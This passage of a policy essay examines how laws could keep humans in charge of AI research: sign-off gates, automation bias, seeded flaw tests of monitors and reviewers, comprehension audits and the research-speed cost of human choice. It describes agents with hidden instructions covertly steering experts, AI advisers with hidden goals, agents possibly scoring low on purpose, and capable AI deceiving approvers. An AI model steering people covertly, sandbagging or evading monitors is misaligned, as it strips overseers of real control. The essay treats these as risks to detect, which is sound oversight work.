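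Requiring human sign-off when a job reaches a limit would sometimes interrupt honest work. If a job on 1,000 chips reached the limit at 11 p.m. and the signers arrived at 9 a.m., the chips would sit idle for a total of 10,000 GPU-hours unless the scheduler gave them to another job. A day's warning would avoid most of these delays, but the laboratory would still need signers on call.

#### Training that never stops

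A promotion gate is designed for training that ends before anyone uses the result. Some companies already update models continuously. The coding company Cursor reported in 2025 that it took one and a half to two hours to deploy each new version of its autocompletion model and collect data for the next update. A laboratory that updated its research agents every two hours would promote 360 versions in 30 days, each changed too little to look like a new model. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, because it begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier.

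The law could require agents to use a frozen copy of the weights while training continues on another copy. Once a month, the laboratory could ask for approval to switch the agents to the newer copy. The signers would compare it with the last copy they had approved, so they would notice if 360 small changes had added up to a large one. The agents would work with weights up to a month old, which could be a considerable handicap when models improve quickly.

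Requiring sign-off before new weights are used is harder with reinforcement learning, because a model in training has to attempt tasks with its newest weights. The law would have to exempt that use. But one of the tasks could be to speed up the laboratory's real training code, in which case an unapproved model would already be helping to build its successor. The exemption should therefore apply only if the model's work stays inside the training run until the signers approve its weights. The laboratory would have to set useful code aside for weeks, and its staff would be tempted to copy the ideas in it.

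#### Better tools with the same weights

Agents can also improve without any training if the laboratory rewrites their instructions, gives them better tools or a longer memory, or organises them differently. Wen and colleagues' nine agents did much better when each had a different starting point, although all nine used the same weights. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A laboratory that found a better way to coordinate its agents could speed up its research considerably without triggering any sign-off requirement based on weights.

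One remedy is to approve the whole system, including the weights, instructions, tools, permissions and number of agents. But staff change instructions many times a day. If every edit needed two signatures, they would either stop improving their tools or sign without reading.

It would be more practical to test the whole system once a month on a fixed set of research problems and require a new approval if its score had risen by more than a set amount since the last approval. Five attempts at each of the eight problems in TasteVal, for example, would use at most 1,600 GPU-hours, a tiny part of a large laboratory's compute. Any change in permissions that let agents start larger runs or edit the monitoring software should need approval straight away, because it could make the system more dangerous without raising its score.

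The monthly test would allow up to a month of unapproved improvement. Scores also vary by chance, so a strict limit would trigger needless reviews and a loose one would miss real gains. The regulator would have to keep the problems secret and replace them regularly, and someone would have to check that the agents were not deliberately scoring low.

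## Checking whether approvals reflect human judgment

A signature on a training run doesn't show that the signer thought about it. Rubber-stamping, which means approving what an AI system proposes without forming an independent judgment, would defeat any rule that counts human decisions. Managers could formally choose every experiment, select every dataset and sign off on every new model while the laboratory's agents ran the research.

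This can happen even when approvers are diligent. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial control rooms. Once a computer runs the plant, the operators mostly watch it and lose skills they no longer use. But they still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need those skills most. The operators are also badly placed to judge the computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

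There are signs of this in AI research. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and the most experienced rated 46% correctly.

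Experience helped in that study, but it doesn't always. The Transmitter describes an experiment with 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used detection software. In another study it describes, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted this and the agents mostly denied it. Asking approvers whether they made up their own minds is therefore a poor test.

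Delegating work to agents has a similar effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. A laboratory that rewards staff for output would discourage the experts' approach.

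An AI adviser can also mislead people deliberately without losing their trust. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, yet more than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public choosing things like fitness trackers, so the size of the effect may differ for executives approving training runs.

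Bodkin and colleagues cite a more encouraging 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is a good reason to require approval from a named person instead of a department.

### The 86% trial

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial of covertly biased agents. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

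For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each specialist analysed data, with help from Claude Code, from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. The specialist had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

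The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, as Turner explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions, hidden from the specialists, to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

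The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A written justification in a sign-off record could therefore paraphrase the agent's memo, even if the signer believes it.

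The trial also casts doubt on the simple remedy of having people commit to an answer before they see the agent's. Specialists who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. Recording the first answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it, but it does let an inspector see how often they do.

The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation. The agent's preference made a matching recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, but a difference that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The specialists also had little at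 stake, since the cooperative didn't exist.

The specialists were not wrong to follow the agent, because both options were defensible. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A laboratory that banned agents from advising its approvers might get more independent but worse decisions. But if a rule is meant to keep people in charge of the direction of research, good work by the agent doesn't satisfy it.

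### How much there is to review

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what reaches them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces roughly 50 million to 100 million transcripts of AI activity a week. Automated monitors flag 100,000 of these, and people read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most one in a million of the total.

If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading every flag would take more than 16,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of over 400 people. Anthropic instead has AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see any. Human review therefore depends heavily on those systems picking the right 50, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

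The number of reviewers also limits what a company can do in an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to examine, reviewing them at 50 a week would take about two years. Staff would presumably work faster in a crisis, but perhaps not fast enough.

Approvals are less of a burden when only a few steps require sign-off. A laboratory that requires signatures for 41 large runs a quarter reviews about three a week, which leaves time to read each proposal properly. The pressure on approvers then comes from holding up work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds, so every hour an approver spends thinking is a visible delay.

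An inspector can start with the laboratory's own approval logs, which can record when a signer opened a proposal, which attachments they opened, what they asked and whether they ever refuse. An executive who approves a 60-page proposal after 40 seconds has not read it. A slow approval proves much less, since the signer may have left the document open without reading it. A signer who never refuses may have received only good proposals. To find out, the inspector needs to see how the signer responds to proposals that ought to be rejected.

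### Seeded tests

In seeded testing, a tester inserts flawed items among genuine ones and measures how many of the flawed items people catch. The US Transportation Security Administration does this at airports by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the test organisers know but the laboratory doesn't.

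Pistillo and colleagues suggest two tests for use in AI companies. Testers could plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, anywhere in the agents' work, then count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They could also submit flawed proposals for the decisions reserved for people and count how many the signers reject. Apollo Research has run tests of the first kind on the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

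A test of a laboratory's sign-off process could work like this:

1. An outside tester takes a genuine proposal and adds one serious flaw. The new training recipe might appear to win only because the old one received half as much compute.
2. One member of the project team submits it as usual, with the agents' summary attached.
3. If the signers approve it, the cluster scheduler recognises the file's hash and refuses to start the run.
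4. The tester records the decision and the reasons for it, then tells the signers.

A signer might reject the proposal because of its budget without noticing the unfair comparison, so the tester should count a flaw as caught only if the signer identified it or asked a question that would have exposed it.

The inspector also needs the rejection rate for genuine proposals. If a manager rejects 18 of 20 flawed proposals but only 5 of 100 genuine ones, they can tell the two apart. If they reject 90 of the 100 genuine ones, they are rejecting nearly everything, so the 18 rejections don't show that they can recognize flaws.

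#### How many tests are enough

Catching 18 of 20 flaws sounds impressive, but 20 tests are too few to establish much. The observed rate is 90%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower limit is the true catch rate at which signers would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more:

190 × 0.683<sup>18</sup> × 0.317<sup>2</sup> + 20 × 0.683<sup>19</sup> × 0.317 + 0.683<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.025

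The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 18, 19 and 20. So the result fits signers who miss almost a third of such flaws as well as signers who miss about one in a hundred. More tests narrow the range slowly:

| Flaws planted | Flaws caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

A laboratory with 41 real approvals a quarter can't handle 200 fake ones. Even 20 would make about a third of all proposals fake. Five a quarter is more realistic, and the inspector could pool the results over a year. The pooled results would describe the approval process as a whole, since no individual signer would have seen enough tests to be scored separately.

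Pooling also suits gates that require two signatures. If each signer misses 10% of flaws and they work independently, only 1% of flaws will get past both. But if both rely on the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same flaws, so the second signature may add little. The tester should therefore send the proposal to both signers and score their joint decision.

#### When signers suspect a test

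Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images, much like baggage X-rays, missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A signer who sees a planted flaw every fortnight will therefore probably be more alert than one who has not seen a serious flaw in two years.

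This makes seeded testing less accurate as a measurement, but it also makes it a better safeguard. If the tests never stop, signers always have a reason to suspect the proposal they are reviewing, and their test results should better reflect how well they catch real flaws. A one-week exercise before an inspection would have neither advantage.

Signers could still learn to recognise fakes, especially if the tester reuses the same kinds of flaw. They might also check with their own agents, which would have no record of a fake proposal's experiments. The tester can avoid most of this problem by altering a real proposal.

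The score also depends on how hard the flaws are to find. A company that chose the flaws itself could plant obvious ones and report a catch rate of 100%. Outside testers could use genuine mistakes that earlier approvers missed, but a capable AI trying to deceive its approvers might produce flaws that are harder to find than any of these. The company could also have one of its models try to get a flawed proposal approved, which resembles an exercise that Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming. This tests persuasion more realistically, provided that the model performs as well as it can.

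### Comprehension audits

Seeded tests measure whether approvers notice flaws. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to check whether people understand the work at all. The people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without an AI's help. If they can't, the laboratory has to stop using the research until they can.

An audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if hundreds of agents did most of it. The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the team, then arrange a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to learn the material from scratch.

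The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the subject well enough to ask their own follow-up questions.

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
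| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands why large neural networks behave as they do. Contributors need to understand this only as well as the rest of the field does, but they must know what data they used, how their code handles a crash and why they changed the plan halfway through.

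#### Grades and consequences

The team passes if at least one person can adequately answer each important question. It passes conditionally if there is a gap in a less important area, with a deadline for correcting it. It fails if there is one critical gap or a pattern of poor answers about an important part of the work.

After a failure, the laboratory may not release any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team shows it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly would have its authority to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold as though it had failed. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

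Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software compares training runs and automatically promotes the best checkpoint to a queue for further testing. The team lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, and a colleague of the lead finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore be promoted based on scores from tests that were never run, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every code change.

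In the second example, an engineer reran a set of tests after an odd result and reported only the second run. His reasons for dropping the first were poor, but he knew what he had done and could discuss its weaknesses, so the team passes with advice to be more rigorous. Distinguishing poor judgment from a lack of judgment makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means that a pass doesn't certify good judgment.

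The standard applies to the team collectively, which suits a research team but not a sign-off requirement. If a junior engineer can answer every question, the team passes even if the executive who approved the work can answer none. A law that relied on sign-off should therefore require auditors to question some of the signers as well. An executive should be able to explain what the run was for, which smaller experiments failed and what evidence would have led them to refuse it, but needn't know how the code handles a crash.

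#### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period.

Among changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by at least one other person held steady at about 80%. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for these changes and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. An inspector who only counted reviews would have missed this decline.

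The decline is roughly what one would expect if reviewers had the same amount of time for nearly three times as much code. It doesn't prove that they understood less, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people comment on, and some reviewers may now ask an AI about a change instead of leaving a comment. The projects are public, and the leading companies may review their private code differently.

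The clearest warning is the drop in human review of changes from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, a volume that suggests heavy automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the spring of 2026. Among projects active throughout the period, the share reviewed by people fell only to about 40%.

#### Sample size and cost

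Auditors can examine only a small part of a large laboratory's work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Auditing 17 contributions gives a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and auditing 22 gives a 90% chance if a tenth would. But even if all 22 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 13%. Audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to catch a single team that doesn't understand what its agents are doing. Auditors could improve their chances of catching such a team by also picking teams whose output has tripled while their review comments have declined.

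Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the laboratory's time. This excludes the work of giving the auditors access. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford the pilot. Finding the auditors would be harder, since they need the expertise of the researchers they question and enough independence to fail them.

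No frontier laboratory has tried the method, and nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade. Bodkin and colleagues want the pilot to show at least 90% agreement. If auditors agreed much less often, the outcome would depend partly on who asked the questions, and a company could reasonably object to halting a major project on that basis. Nervousness or limited English could also make a knowledgeable researcher seem ignorant, although auditors are supposed to allow for both.

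### Measuring deference directly

A signer could catch every planted flaw, pass an audit and still follow the agents whenever two options are both reasonable. Many of the specialists in the 86% trial had good reasons for choosing the agent's option, but those reasons came from the agent. Because choosing that option was not an error, a test with planted flaws would not have detected the specialists' deference.

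A laboratory could repeat the trial on its own decisions. When outside reviewers judge two proposals about equally good, the laboratory would flip a coin to decide which one the agents' memo recommends. If signers choose the recommended proposal in 17 or more of 20 cases, the memo is clearly influencing them, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 800 if the memo had no effect. The laboratory would lose little by following a random recommendation, since both proposals were acceptable.

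The signers would need to agree in advance to occasional tests of this kind, since the agents would be concealing how they arrived at a recommendation. Training or instructing agents to conceal this from the people who oversee them is also risky. In a safer version, a person would write both memos and use software to pick one at random, which would take perhaps a day's work for each decision.

Some deference to the agents' recommendations would be fine. Executives routinely rely on expert advice, and always rejecting it would show no more thought. But if the recommendation determines nearly every choice between reasonable options, the agents are setting the direction of research, and an inspector applying the experiment-choice test should not count those choices as human.

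## Whether human choice of experiments slows AI research

Deciding which experiments to run takes longer than signing a form, so a laboratory that must have people make that decision will object that the rule slows its research. The size of the delay depends on what else the research has to wait for.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. If part of the program can run on only one processor, adding more speeds up only the rest, and the single-processor part soon takes up most of the running time. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to research in which AI speeds up some steps but not others.

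Suppose that before AI, one research cycle took 100 days, from choosing an experiment to interpreting its results. People spent a share h of that time choosing the experiment. Another share, c, went on waiting for chips to become free and for runs to finish. AI now does everything else a times as fast, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + c + (1 − h − c)/a)

If h = 5%, a = 50 and no time is spent waiting for compute, people still need 5 days of the original 100-day cycle to choose experiments, while the other 95 days of work shrink to 1.9. The cycle then takes 6.9 days, about 14.5 times as fast as before. If AI also chose the experiments, 50 times as fast as people do, the cycle would take 2 days, a speed-up of 50.

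If waiting for compute took 40 of the original 100 days, the cycle takes 5 + 40 + 1.1 = 46.1 days when people choose the experiments, a speed-up of about 2.2. It takes 41.2 days when AI chooses them, a speed-up of about 2.4. Human choice adds 4.9 days with or without the wait for compute, which more than triples the 2-day cycle but lengthens the 41-day cycle by about 12%.

| Share of the original cycle spent waiting for compute | Speed-up if people choose | Speed-up if AI chooses | Time added by human choice |
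|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5 | 50 | 245% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 42% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 12% |

The experiment-choice test is an awkward way to slow AI progress. When compute is scarce, a laboratory can comply easily, but the test hardly slows its research. The test slows research a great deal when compute is plentiful, which gives the laboratory a strong reason to have people rubber-stamp experiments instead of choosing them.

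The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a researcher chooses the next experiment while the current one is running, her five days add no delay because they overlap with the forty days of waiting. She can't do this when the choice depends on the result, but she can often plan for the likely results. For example, she might plan to try longer training documents on a bigger model if they help, and to test the model's memory if they don't.

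### Time spent waiting for people

The best-known figure on human delay comes from Anthropic, which found that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for people. Without those waits, a session would take about a fifth as long, but research wouldn't necessarily go five times as fast.

If a researcher has ten sessions open and each is idle 80% of the time, two are still working on average, and she can open more. Sessions also wait for many reasons besides the choice of experiments. They may need a password or a correction, or the researcher may have gone home for the night. A ten-minute decision that arises at 7 p.m. and waits until 9 a.m. delays the session by 14 hours. A laboratory could avoid most of that delay by adding a second shift, with people still making every choice.

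The 80% is also a share of today's cycle, after AI has sped up the rest, whereas h is a share of the original cycle. In the 6.9-day cycle, people's five days make up 72% of the time, though they were 5% of the original cycle. Leaving compute aside, an 80% share today would mean an original share of about 7% if AI does the other work fifty times as fast, or 29% if it does it ten times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the human share of the current cycle is large when AI has taken over nearly everything else.

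### Research taste

This use of Amdahl's law includes only the time people take to choose experiments, assuming AI would choose equally good ones. Human choice would also waste compute if AI chose better experiments, but could be worth the time it takes if AI chose worse ones.

Research taste is good judgment about what is worth investigating, how far to believe a result and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this than AI. Its main evidence on how fast the gap is shrinking is the test on 129 wrong turns by researchers, in which the best model's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

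The way Anthropic picked those moments favours the models. If a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other, the model will do better in 80% of the cases where the researcher chose badly, even though their judgment is equally good. So a model could score 64% with worse judgment than the researcher's. The judge also knew in advance that the researcher's step had led nowhere. But a moment that misled a good researcher was probably harder than average for the model too, which biases the score somewhat in the opposite direction.

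The increase is more informative than either score because every model was tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, the 95% confidence interval around the 64% score runs from roughly 55% to 72%, and the 51% score is indistinguishable from chance.

Anthropic argues that AI may eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. It also argues, more cautiously, that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired taste, because people who spend their time setting direction can each steer far more work. A rule requiring humans to choose experiments would leave most of this second speedup intact.

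In TasteVal, human experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, which gives a rough idea of how much poorer human choices could slow research. If that ratio held in the example with 40 days of waiting, AI-chosen experiments would need about 17 days of compute. The cycle would take 18.6 days instead of 46.1, so human choice would make it about two and a half times as long, rather than 12% longer. At the low end of the confidence interval, where experts need 1.15 times as much compute, the AI-run cycle would take 36 days. TasteVal's choice of problems probably helped the models, so I would treat 2.3 as a high estimate for research in general.

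A laboratory could avoid the wasted compute by having people choose from the agents' best ideas. This works only if people usually pick what the agents would have picked, and the more reliably they do, the harder it is to argue that people are setting the direction.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Where the actual slowdown falls in the table depends on how far cheap AI labour can make up for scarce compute. Researchers with more time can design smaller experiments, learn more from old results and catch bugs before they waste a run. But eventually they have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

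*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several bottlenecks that could slow research. Human labour becomes the bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of the process. Compute can also be the bottleneck, whether it is needed for experiments, for running the agents, or for training the final model. Requiring people to choose the experiments keeps the human labour bottleneck in place and does nothing about the compute ones.

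Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Those with σ below 1 are complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A standard formula for research output R from compute K and labour L, giving both equal weight, is

R = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

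When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(KL), which is a Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows what happens if AI makes labour fifty times as productive while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Relationship | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements | 2.0 times |
| 1 | Neither | 7.1 times |
| 2 | Substitutes | 16.3 times |

With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a cycle in which half of the original time goes to work that AI can't speed up. With higher values of σ, a laboratory can partly work around its lack of chips, and slow human choices delay its research more.

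Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, research compute and labour were substitutes. Their second model accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, which reduces the number of full-size experiments that the same chips can run each year. In that model, compute and labour were complements.

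So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are too limited to settle this, since they cover four companies over eleven years, or at most 44 yearly observations. They also end before research agents did much of the work, so they mostly show how well extra people made up for a shortage of chips.

The human share may also change over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. As technology improves, AI gets more research out of each chip, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The model omits shortages of compute for experiments and training by design, so it is most relevant to the top row of the Amdahl table. There, cutting the human share from 5% to 1% would raise the speed-up from 14.5 to about 34. A legal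 requirement for human choice would stop that share from shrinking, however good AI became at choosing. The slowdown it causes would therefore probably grow over the years, even if it were negligible when the law took effect.

### How much faster coding speeds up research

Much of a speed-up in coding can be lost before it reaches the finished model, because coding is only part of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's working time and nothing else got faster, her research output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under a Cobb-Douglas function.

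Even that is probably too high. Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains, and its staff now build exploratory tools they wouldn't otherwise have built. If AI used twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code would be fourfold and her output would double.

Faster researchers still need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

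labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same compute, doubling research labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, and increasing it 2.8-fold makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles the pace of progress.

These figures exclude any help AI gives with reading, planning and interpreting results, so the true gain could be larger. In March 2026, the median respondent in an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff estimated that AI increased their output fourfold compared with having no AI. Under the same model, a fourfold increase would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic thinks the real increase in output was somewhat lower.

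### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates based on code or opinion polls require guessing how research labour turns into better models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, the evaluator METR instead looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and then asked why.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let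 it use its models for free for the analysis. Lorica writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not be surprising.

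The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7.

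When the analysis included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Benchmarks are also a limited guide to broader ability, and Anthropic's models now score close to full marks on many of them.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the 1.9 figure would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers had seen "signs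 of life".

If the estimate is right, Anthropic therefore doubled its pace while people were still closely involved. By Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that AI has not sped up took at most half of the original cycle. A drafter would also need to know how much of that time went to human choice and how much to waiting for compute, which the estimate doesn't show.

#### The redactions

Evidence on this question may exist, but the public can't see it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that the assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration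 over the next year, but readers can't check that finding.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

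Outside access is still worth having, as a comparison with Anthropic's own statements shows. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

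#### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. Suppose algorithms used to provide 60% of the improvement and compute 40%. If the overall rate of improvement doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to provide 160% of the former total, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

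Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't changed, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's best guess, which she calls very uncertain, is that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work as though they had ten days for every one, while staff informally report about twelve.

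If labour is ten times as fast, the work that people still do at their old speed took at most a tenth of researchers' original time. In Cotra's model, if removing that remaining delay doubled the speed of labour again, the rate of algorithmic progress would rise by only a factor of √2, or about 41%, with the same compute. Human choice would then slow Anthropic somewhat, but considerably less than in the example with unlimited compute.

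### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI help lets each researcher test more ideas, which gives the company a strong incentive to allocate more chips to research too. If labour and research compute both doubled relative to their old trends, progress would also double in Greenblatt's model, but labour would account for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration before this correction for compute, it would account for about 44% after it.

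This doesn't contradict the finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate budget. But it is a point about incentives, and outsiders can't check it without figures on how Anthropic divides its chips. If Tadepalli is right, then, as he concludes, limits on research compute would slow progress more reliably than rules about who chooses the experiments.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a more sceptical explanation. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from training in step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training on a large scale. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they were not yet good enough. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly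 doubled, but not until late 2025.

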